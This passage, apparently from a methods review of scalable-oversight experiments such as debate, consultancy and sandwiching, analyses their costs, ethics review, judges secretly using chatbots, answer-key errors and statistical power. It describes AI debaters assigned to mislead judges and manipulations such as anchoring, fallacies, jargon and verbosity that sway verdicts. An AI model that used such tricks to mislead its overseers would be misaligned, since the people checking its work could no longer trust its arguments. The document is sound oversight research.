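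The crowd estimate below uses Liu and colleagues' pay and exclusion rate, and the one-third platform fee that Rahman and colleagues paid. It assumes half the judges earn the 50-cent bonus. The specialist estimate uses Jaffe and Sherburn's $119 an hour and allows an hour per judgment, about as long as Barnes and Christiano's judges spent on a physics debate. It also assumes the crowd estimate's exclusion rate, no platform fee because the team recruits directly, and 80 candidates who each take a one-hour paid test, of whom 40 become judges. Staff time is a guess in both estimates.

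| | Crowd workers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Usable judgments | 400 | 400 |
| Share kept | 92.25% | 92.25% (assumed) |
| Judgments paid for | 434 | 434 |
| Time per judgment | 15 minutes | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Pay per judgment, with bonus | $4.75 | $119 |
| Total pay for judging | $2,062 | $51,646 |
| Pay for screening | none | $9,520 (assumed) |
| Platform fee | $687 | none (assumed) |
| Staff time at $50 an hour (assumed) | $2,000 for 40 hours | $10,000 for 200 hours |
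| **Total** | **$4,749** | **$71,166** |

The basic pay for 400 crowd sessions is only $1,800. Replacing excluded judgments, paying bonuses and covering the fee raise the total to about $2,750, and staff time adds nearly as much again. Doubling the number of judgments would cost about another $2,750, since the survey would already exist. Budgets can still constrain a small academic group. Liu and colleagues halved a planned $1 bonus for budgetary reasons, which saved at most $200 before fees. A modest grant would remove a constraint of that size, and an AI company would hardly face it.

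Money limits what researchers can try with specialists. The same $71,000 would pay for fifteen runs of the crowd study, each with a new version of the protocol. A specialist judgment costs about 25 times as much in pay because the hourly rate is between six and seven times as high and the judgment takes four times as long. Both the rate and the time depend on the question. At the $40 an hour that a biologist would earn by using all the time allowed for an *ABC-Bench* task, judging pay falls to about $17,400. At the $14 an hour in *M2-Verify*, it falls to about $6,100, so much of the cost depends on how strictly researchers define an expert. If each item took as much work as one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, 400 items would cost more than $3.6 million.

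The formula also assumes that enough specialists exist and agree to take part. Forty judges would need to give about 11 hours each. If only 15 agreed, each would have to find 29 hours around a full-time job, and the study would take correspondingly longer. Higher pay would persuade some others to join, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists in a narrow field.

### Ethics review and unreleased models

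At most universities, a committee decides whether a study with human participants may go ahead. Rahman and colleagues obtained approval, as did Carro and colleagues. The board at Brown University decided that Liu and colleagues' study did not formally count as human subjects research, so it needed no review. In all three studies, people read arguments online and chose between two answers, so how long a team waits depends partly on how its board classifies the work.

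These experiments raise questions for an ethics board because they involve trying to persuade some people of falsehoods. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI advisers sources that included real misinformation about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views were less accurate after the consultancies than before. Detective stories carry less risk, and Liu and colleagues also left out stories about serious crimes to spare participants discomfort.

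*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, the experiment itself and interpreting the results could together take weeks to months. It concludes that researchers can't repeat such a study for every new AI system. Laboratory work needs more supervision than reading a debate, so this is probably an upper estimate for an online study. The permission-policy study had no sponsoring employer or university and no access to an ethics board. It went ahead without an ethics review, which university researchers usually can't do, after obtaining informed consent and without recording names.

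Recruitment is even harder when the model is unreleased. The researchers who tested one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks asked everyone who registered about their citizenship and any military affiliation. An anonymous crowd from 35 countries would poorly suit a study that needs this much vetting. Showing judges a finished transcript reveals less about a model than letting them question it, but some protocols depend on the judge's questions.

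Secrecy also limits what other researchers can learn from a study. Three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Despite repeated attempts, they got only one person from industry to agree to an interview. They also warn that developers may update a model mid-trial, so that early and late participants use different systems. A team that spends months finding specialists is more likely to have this problem than one that finishes in two weeks.

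### Judges who ask a chatbot

A crowd worker can paste a debate into a chatbot instead of reading it and submit the chatbot's verdict, which researchers then record as a person's judgment. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured how common this kind of cheating is by running the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Its checks flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants for using a language model, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

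The choice of platform clearly matters, but the Prolific figure is based on only four people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%, and the figure leaves out anyone who used a chatbot without being caught by the checks. Both groups had to have an approval rate above 98%, so a good record on Mechanical Turk was no protection. Liu and colleagues' stricter requirement of 100% may not help much either.

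The effect on a comparison between two protocols is easy to work out. Suppose that a share $c$ of the judges let a chatbot decide, and that this share is the same under both protocols. If debate raises people's accuracy by $g_h$ compared with consultancy, and a chatbot's by $g_m$, the study will observe a gain of

$$g = (1-c)\,g_h + c\,g_m$$

If debate really helps people by 10 percentage points and makes no difference to the chatbot, the observed gain is 9.2 points when 8% of judges cheat and 1.6 points when 83.7% do. The error at 8% is small compared with the uncertainty in most of these studies, but at 83.7% it would hide the effect almost completely. This calculation understates the error if cheating is more common under one protocol, for example because its transcripts are longer. Cheating also matters a great deal in a condition where judges are supposed to have no help, because the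 chatbot gives them the help that the experiment withholds.

Researchers don't have a reliable way to catch crowd workers who use language models to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of them had seen answers that they attributed to a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or had learned what to look for. Only five of the 44 used detection software. Seventeen had rejected submissions, but the signs they relied on are often impossible to verify, so some honest workers may have lost their pay. Warning participants against chatbots may also give the idea to people who hadn't thought of using one.

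Chatbot use is hard to detect in debate studies because the main result is a choice between two answers, which leaves no writing to examine. Rahman and colleagues required a comment of at least 50 characters in every round, which gives researchers something to read, but a chatbot can write those comments too. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots or any other source. Liu and colleagues' speed limit would catch someone who skipped the reading, but not someone who opened each speech, waited for the countdown and then copied the text into a chatbot.

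Researchers can supervise a few well-paid contractors more closely. For *ABC-Bench*, the researchers used Upwork's screenshot feature to check that biologists weren't using AI, and compared their submissions with model-generated answers. Screenshots don't show a second device. Comparing answers can expose copying in a long piece of work, but it is of very little use for a two-way choice. If their mistakes are unrelated, a judge who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time will agree on 74% of such questions without any copying.

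Undetected chatbot use is most damaging in studies that test whether a language model can replace human judges. If some of the human judges submit a chatbot's verdicts as their own, the study is partly comparing one model with another, and people and models will appear to agree more than they do.

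## Finding tasks that suit both the judge and the model

A study also needs questions that the model can answer but the judges can't answer alone, since otherwise the model can give them little or no help. Someone must be able to establish the right answers so that the experimenters can score the judges' verdicts. The judges must also be able to follow the argument in a short session, often about fifteen minutes for crowd workers.

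Questions that meet some of these conditions are easy to find. In the New York University code debates, a computer could check the answers, but the judges saw through nearly every dishonest consultant. Barnes and Christiano's physics puzzles were hard enough to mislead people, but judges spent about an hour on each debate. People can follow arguments about divisive political questions, but Carro and colleagues point out that such questions often have no objective answer to score against.

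The conditions also conflict, because a question that is harder for the judge is usually harder for the expert who has to settle it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired clinicians to answer 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the official key. Two clinicians answered each question with full internet access, spending a median of 29 minutes on it, but each agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers marked these questions as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong.

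Debate also needs a wrong answer that somebody can defend. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its creators hoped its difficulty would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments" (quoted in *Safetywashing*, 2024). *FindTheFlaws* asked specialists to write misleading solutions to these questions, but the answer options had to be changed in 19 cases, most often because the specialists couldn't argue well enough for any of the wrong ones. Honest arguments can be faulty too. Programmers found flaws in GPT-4's argument for the correct verdict on 323 of 648 coding problems.

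### Hiding the text

The common workaround is to give the debaters information the judge lacks, usually with the QuALITY reading questions. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only what they quote. This meets all four conditions because the judge can't answer without help, the debaters can answer, any careful reader of the story can confirm the answer, and a few quotations are quick to read. The gap remains as models improve because the judge still can't read the story.

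The drawback, as with the unread lease, is that the only thing the judge lacks is the text. Software guarantees that the judge always has some genuine quotations as evidence. The argument is then mostly about which passages matter. Carro and colleagues expect the eventual gap between people and AI systems to include reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues doubt that success on tasks made difficult by withholding information will carry over to harder real problems.

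Carro and colleagues instead asked about scientific and technical developments that most people haven't followed. In one question, the judge had to decide whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded early research into them and then gave up. Across all the questions, people were right 48% of the time before reading anything, which is about chance. In the main debate condition, with no text hidden from the judge, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%.

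This is evidence that debate can help people even when there is no artificial information gap. But the questions are about isolated facts and need little reasoning, so a judge with a search engine could settle many of them. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them. For example, they count as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might want to qualify.

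Researchers can arrange a gap in skill between the judge and the model, but the results can then take more work to evaluate. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little software experience guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program. The study uses an expert evaluation of how well the finished document matches what the user wanted. There is no answer key to reuse, so every new document needs another evaluation.

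### An unreliable assistant

The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on practice exams in subjects from school to professional level, so people lack the knowledge to answer many of its questions. QuALITY's questions are about a story, which participants could see but couldn't read properly in the five minutes they had. Participants could ask a language model anything they liked and restart the conversation whenever they suspected the model was sticking to an earlier mistake.

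Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the five.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
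| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. They reported that the model was good at recalling facts and bad at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

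Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth participant on each task. One scored 84% on MMLU unaided and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so neither could serve as a non-expert. With them included, average unaided accuracy would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The exclusion makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, but it removes the people whom the model was least likely to help. It also shows how much a task's suitability depends on who signs up.

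The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody could tell them in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. This seems to have made little difference, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. Their overconfidence is more worrying, as the weighted vote was right on only 81% of the 84 MMLU questions where it reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

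### Answering what they knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right, compared with 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This is the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model was what helped.

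That isn't decisive, because people probably talk for longer about difficult questions, and they might have done even worse on those without the conversation. But a rough calculation suggests that the simple strategy could have been enough. Suppose people know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions, recognise when they know it, and otherwise copy a model that is right with probability $m$. Their accuracy will be

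$$A = k + (1-k)\,m$$

People who know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest will score 57.2%, which is what participants scored on MMLU without help. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 75.6%. Participants who used the model scored 75.4%.

The close match is partly luck, because the questions people know are probably easier for the model too, and copying would then help less than the formula predicts. Still, the calculation shows that people could have got this score without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. This explanation doesn't work for QuALITY, where people hadn't read the stories and so couldn't already know what happened in them. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between accuracy and the length of the conversation, so the QuALITY result is better evidence that people and model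 were combining different abilities.

For their own Study 1, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. When the researchers asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

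Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong but, based on their overall accuracy, missed about 103 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both.

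Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-turn debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, which wasn't a significant improvement. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but that analysis was unplanned, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

### Twenty minutes of research

Study 2 gave people much more opportunity to check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Basic pay alone came to about $89,000.

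Participants who received the research questions scored 73% and those who didn't scored 74% (p = 0.19). They would have scored about the same by accepting GPT-4's answer and skipping the research. A separate group of ten people who did the research without GPT-4 also scored 73%. That group was too small for a precise comparison, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, but its two best scorers beat all 106 participants in the main experiment.

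On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They ended up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This happened despite a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which the researchers added for the last 39 participants. GPT-4's suggestions were also rather poor. Specialists who reviewed its suggestions for the twelve questions it got wrong thought only 39% would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

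Nobody hid any text from these participants. One of them read up on the exceptions to the hearsay rule and wrongly concluded that the evidence in the question met several of them. Anyone can find the rule with a search engine, but applying it takes legal training. A QuALITY experiment can't show how well a protocol works on questions with this kind of difficulty.

The study provides little evidence about stronger protocols. In *Confirmation Bias*, the later conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that they didn't test debate over several turns, and that expert judges might be less prone to the bias. They also recommend a tougher baseline, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right. A judge who always agrees with the adviser will be as accurate as the model in open consultancy, but right only half the time in ordinary consultancy.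 They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy.

### When the model catches up

The same formula shows why a result like the one on MMLU won't last. People who answer what they know and copy the rest beat the model by

$$A - m = k\,(1-m)$$

With $k$ at 43%, this is 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time, and only 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. A protocol that does help people find mistakes faces a similar limit, because it can't correct more mistakes than the model makes.

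In 2022, the best MMLU result from Bowman and colleagues' model was 24 points below the estimate for experts, which left plenty of room for a protocol to help. Carro and colleagues' questions, published in October 2026, leave much less. Before reading any debate, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 86% of them correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 93%. People averaged 48%, so the questions are still hard for the public, but anyone who wanted the answers would do well to just ask the model.

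A human study takes long enough for this to happen before it is published. Recchia and colleagues' two experiments used model versions from March and June 2023, but the full paper appeared in July 2025 and the conference version in 2026. Carro and colleagues' debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's strongest model when the paper came out. *FindTheFlaws* selected most of its clinicians' questions because one version of GPT-4 from January 2024 had failed them, so a later model may well answer them easily.

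Once models stop making mistakes on the questions, researchers can keep the experiment useful by assigning the model the wrong answer to argue for. Even a very capable model can still mislead a judge this way, and a more capable one may do it better. However, this tests whether judges can detect deliberate deception, and a supervisor also needs to catch errors the model makes when it is trying to answer correctly. Those errors occur on questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where the answer key is least reliable.

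### Judges who are experts

As models overtake the public, the natural response is to use specialists as judges. But in experiments with non-expert judges, a specialist such as a surgeon provided the right answers. When the surgeon becomes the judge, researchers need someone or something more reliable than the surgeon to check the verdicts.

Suppose the answer key for a set of two-option questions is wrong a share $e$ of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. The measured difference between two protocols will then be $1-2e$ times the real difference, so with a key that is 10% wrong, a ten-point benefit will look like eight. That is tolerable, but mistakes in the key matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on four questions in a hundred and a model is wrong on 40, almost all of their disagreements will be the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong on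 only four, it will disagree with the key about eight times, and about half of those disagreements will be mistakes in the key. A judge whom the model persuades of the correct answer may therefore be marked wrong.

Experts who write a new answer key may also be influenced by the model. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* saw GPT-4's answer to each question, and partway through, the researchers told them that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. One clinician, who worked on all 319 questions, then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed. The questions before and after the warning were different, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 had influenced anyone, but collecting experts' answers before showing them the model's would be safer.

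Another approach is to ask experts for less than a full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that rule out one wrong option to estimate a model's accuracy on problems that no single expert could solve. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. If every question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, each wrong answer the model gives has a one-in-three chance of being ruled out, so if experts reject 10% of the model's answers, about 30% are wrong.

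This method can estimate an average over many questions, and it could compare judges' accuracy under two protocols in the same way. It can't show whether a particular verdict was right unless the judge chose the option the expert had ruled out. Experts also reject the options they know about rather than random ones, so researchers need to take some care in deciding which expert sees which question.

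### Results that should outlast the model

People change more slowly than models, so findings about how people judge should last longest. The tendency to treat a search that finds nothing as confirmation doesn't depend on anything specific to GPT-4, and a more fluent model would probably make it worse. The unaided scores should also hold for similar people, provided they actually work without help.

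Findings that depend on a model's weaknesses are likely to stop holding as models improve. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic, and many of the people who outdid GPT-3.5 on a question in Study 1 had caught it contradicting itself. Neither approach would help much against a model that calculates correctly and keeps its lies consistent. A finding that debate didn't help because the model was a poor liar, as GPT-4 was in Michael and colleagues' study, is likely to become outdated for the same reason.

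It is harder to predict whether a ranking of protocols will last. Irving and Askell trusted such comparisons more than absolute scores, which is sensible when a change affects both protocols equally. But a better model might improve more as a lone dishonest consultant than as a dishonest debater with an opponent, which would widen debate's lead. It might also learn to build obfuscated arguments that its opponent can't untangle, which would shrink the lead.

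An experiment that uses only one model can't distinguish between these possibilities. Running the same protocol with an older and a newer model would at least show which way the gap is moving. In a 2025 study of four oversight games played by models, Engels and colleagues varied the strength of both sides. Every protocol's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Stronger judges did better in the debate game, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the judges got stronger, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. With human judges, each additional model requires recruiting people for another set of judgments.

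## How many judgments a study needs

The number of judgments a comparison needs depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of that size.

Suppose judges are right with probability $p_1$ under debate and $p_2$ under consultancy, and all judgments are independent. The number of judgments needed under each protocol is then about

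$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For the usual 5% significance threshold, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84, so $(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2$ is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much single verdicts vary. They vary most when judges are right about half the time.

Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy with human debate and 74% with human consultancy. For a true difference of that size, the formula gives 257 judgments per protocol, and a slightly more exact version gives 260. The study had 154 for debate and 96 for consultancy, so the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) was about 5.4 points. If debate really is ten points better, an exact repeat of the study would have only a 46% chance of detecting the effect (its power).

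Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table assumes that judges' accuracy with consultancy stays at 74% and that a team completes 14 sessions a week, as Michael and colleagues did on average.

| Accuracy with debate | Difference | Judgments per protocol | Weeks for both protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
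| 89% | 15 points | 102 | 15 |
| 84% | 10 points | 257 | 37 |
| 79% | 5 points | 1,125 | 161 |
| 77% | 3 points | 3,223 | 460 |

A five-point advantage would be valuable in a training method, but detecting it at that pace would take three years. Studies also need somewhat more judgments when accuracy is lower. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% takes 353 judgments per protocol, about a hundred more than detecting one from 74% to 84%.

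Low power makes null results hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued. A study of that size would detect a real ten-point difference only about a third of the time.

### Why small studies overstate effects

Low power also inflates the results that reach significance. With a standard error of 5.4 points, a difference has to be at least 10.5 points to be significant. If the true advantage of debate is 10 points and many teams run the same study, just under half will get a significant result, and those results will average 14.6 points.

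The distortion is worse if the true advantage is smaller. If it is 5 points, about 15% of the teams will get a significant result, and those teams' estimates will average more than 13 points. This happens even if no team does anything wrong, because only estimates that are too high reach significance.

Michael and colleagues' percentages imply 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, a difference of 10.5 points. That is about the smallest difference that could have been significant in their study. The true advantage may or may not be smaller, so a team planning a replication shouldn't count on ten points. If the true advantage is seven points, a study with 260 judgments per protocol would have 48% power, and the team would need about 555 per protocol to get back to 80%.

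### Many judgments from a few judges

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but in many of these studies a few people each judge a lot of questions. If some judges are better than others, one judge's verdicts tend to be right or wrong together. Another verdict from the same person then adds less information than a verdict from someone new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

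$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments per judge and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the correlation between judgments by the same judge. Dividing the number of judgments by $D$ gives the number of independent judgments they are worth. If all judges are equally good, the ICC is zero and nothing is lost.

A reasonable guess for the ICC is 0.05, though the evidence is thin. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, ten people each answered 48 questions without help from GPT-4. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 12 points, while chance alone would produce about 6, which implies an ICC of about 0.05. For human debates, the variation between judges in Michael and colleagues' statistical model implies an ICC of about 0.06 on the model's log-odds scale. Both estimates come from fewer than twenty people.

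Suppose 20 judges each judge 13 debates, and another 20 each judge 13 consultancies. Each protocol has the 260 judgments that the formula asks for, but the design effect is

$$D = 1 + 12 \times 0.05 = 1.6$$

so they are worth only about 162 independent judgments, and the power falls from 80% to 61%.

Asking the same judges to do more is an inefficient way to make up the loss. Each would have to judge about 35 sessions, for a total of 706 per protocol. With 65 judges per protocol, fewer than five sessions each would be enough. However many sessions they judge, 20 judges with an ICC of 0.05 can never provide more information than 400 independent judgments ($20/0.05$). In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, an extreme case, the average for people using the model on MMLU came from four people answering 100 questions each. At the same ICC, those 400 answers are equivalent to about 67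 independent judgments.

The penalty shrinks when every judge serves in both conditions. A good judge then raises the accuracy of both debate and consultancy, and this drops out when the researchers subtract one from the other. If each judge makes $m$ judgments under each protocol, the design effect for the difference becomes

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho - m\,\rho'$$

where $\rho'$ is the correlation between a judge's verdicts under one protocol and the same judge's verdicts under the other. If $\rho'$ is also 0.05, the design effect in the example falls from 1.6 to 0.95, slightly better than with independent judgments. If $\rho'$ is half as large, the design effect is about 1.28.

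How much of the difference between judges cancels out depends on whether the same people are good at both protocols. In Michael and colleagues' model, judges varied both in general skill and in how well they handled consultancy specifically. For AI consultancy, the estimated variance in this specific ability (2.8) was 14 times the estimated variance in general skill (0.2). The estimate is uncertain because there were only 76 AI consultancies, but it is a reason not to assume that a good debate judge is also good at questioning a lone adviser.

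People who discuss a question before voting also influence one another, so Carro and colleagues treated each chat room as a unit when they analysed their group discussions.

### Few questions

Reusing questions causes the same problem. If twenty people read one debate, a single clever lie can mislead all of them, so their verdicts are weaker evidence about debate in general than verdicts on twenty different debates. The problem gets worse with more judgments per question and when the questions differ more in difficulty. Using the same questions for both protocols removes most of the problem from the comparison, but not the part that arises because a protocol helps more on some questions than on others.

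Questions can vary more than judges. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the standard deviation between questions was 0.85 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.29 between participants. All 106 participants in the main experiment answered the same 48 questions, so the two groups faced equally hard material and the comparison between them was precise. But any claim about law, surgery and Lojban questions in general rests on a sample of 48 questions, despite the 5,088 answers.

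### Four manipulations, four stories

Liu and colleagues had far more judges than most debate experiments, but their study was still too small to answer one of its main questions, whether rhetorical tricks win debates regardless of who is right. In each debate about a detective story, two models gave three speeches each. They set out facts, then accused a suspect, then replied to the other side. The judge never saw the original story.

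For each of four stories, the researchers generated one ordinary debate. They then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to include a manipulation, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. They tried four manipulations on each side and made two versions of each, which came to 64 manipulated debates. They planned for five people to read each manipulated debate and twenty to read each ordinary one. After exclusions, 369 judges remained.

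Across all four manipulations, verdicts shifted towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Judges chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when its speeches contained the manipulation, and 50% of the time when its opponent's did. The shift is half the difference between those two rates. No single manipulation had a significant effect.

| Manipulation | What changed | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
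|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Order of information, to exploit the weight people give to what comes first | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning, such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | A longer case, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

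These results are consistent with each other, because only about 74 people read debates with any one manipulation, which makes each estimate much less certain than the combined one. All four estimates are in the same direction, and a test found no evidence that they differ (p = 0.96). The study is good evidence that such manipulations work on average, but it can't show which ones do. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret as a bias, since the longer speeches contained an additional reason that a sensible judge might give some weight.

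The size of the combined effect depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new one. Unfiltered manipulation might well have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge, so the filtered debates may be closer to what a human judge would eventually face.

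Testing one manipulation with the same design would take roughly 1,300 people. The intervals in the table imply standard errors of about 5.7 points, but detecting a shift of 8.6 points with 80% power requires a standard error of just under 3.1. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study would need about three and a half times as many people. Testing all four manipulations, with a stricter threshold to allow for the four tests, would take about 1,800.

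If Liu and colleagues' exclusion rate held, the team would have to pay about 1,410 people to end up with 1,300. Paying them $4.50 each, plus the 50-cent bonus for about half of them, would cost about $6,700. At the specialist rate of $119 a judgment assumed in the earlier cost estimate, it would cost about $168,000.

Most of the 1,300 people would read debates with one of the other three manipulations, or with none. A study of a single manipulation, in which half of the readers saw it on one side and half on the other, would need only about 265 people and $1,400 in pay. Liu and colleagues paid for more than enough judges to test one manipulation, but divided them among four.

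The small number of stories causes a different problem. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But within each story, the same suspect was always accused first. The real culprit was accused first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. The suspects accused first may have looked guiltier, and recruiting more judges for the same four stories wouldn't show whether that or speaking order explains the difference.

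The judges' explanations raise a similar doubt. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Focusing on physical evidence might be a good habit to teach, or the evidence might have been more helpful in the easier stories.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% for other judges). However, they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict. Someone who has just voted against a debater has a reason to call that debater biased, so the result doesn't show that noticing manipulation protects people from it.

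### Whether debate helps some judges more than others

A study that can detect an average benefit is usually too small to show who benefits. To test whether debate helps experts more than novices, researchers have to estimate an interaction, which is debate's advantage among experts minus its advantage among novices. The estimate for each group uses only half of the data, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors.

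If a study divides $N$ judgments equally among the four combinations of judge and protocol, and a single judgment has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard errors are approximately

$$SE_{\text{average effect}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs sixteen times.

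Suppose debate raises experts' accuracy by 15 points and novices' by 5. The average advantage is 10 points, which takes about 514 judgments to detect. The difference between the groups is also 10 points, but detecting it takes about 2,060. If the advantages are instead 12.5 and 7.5 points, the average is the same, but detecting the difference takes about 8,200 judgments. Half of those have to come from experts, which would cost about $490,000 at $119 per judgment.

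Rahman and colleagues compared judges with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among the mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and 4.7 among the sceptical ones (p = 0.2). When the researchers tested whether the advantage differed between the groups, they got a p-value of 0.13, so the results don't establish that debate works for one group and not the other. If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 23 points, which means debate might help mainstream judges far more, or it might help both groups about equally.

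The results of Recchia and colleagues' first study make this mistake easy. Participants who questioned GPT-3.5 without first reading arguments for both answers scored significantly below the model's 75% (69%, p = 0.003), while those who had read the arguments did not (73%, p = 0.37). The difference between the two groups wasn't significant, but anyone who saw only the two p-values might think the arguments had raised participants' scores.

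That study had 192 participants because a calculation beforehand showed that this would give 85% power to detect a small effect. The calculation was for whether people using the model would beat the model alone. It did not cover whether the arguments helped, and a study with high power for its main question can have very little for a comparison that other researchers later cite.

Carro and colleagues did plan for an interaction, in which the effect of the protocol depends on the judge's initial belief. They assumed an interaction of "medium" size by a common statistical convention and calculated that they needed 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups. For right-or-wrong answers near 50% accuracy, a medium interaction means that the gap in accuracy between judges with true and false beliefs would typically differ from its average across protocols by 25 percentage points, which would be remarkable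 in this field.

Carro and colleagues had 507 participants, but only 45 to 47 in each belief group of the main debate condition. Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among judges who began with a false belief and by about 9 among those who began with a true one. The interval for the difference between these gains runs from about −3 to 35 points. They treat the pattern as descriptive and note that the judges with false beliefs had more room to improve.

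### What the published studies can detect

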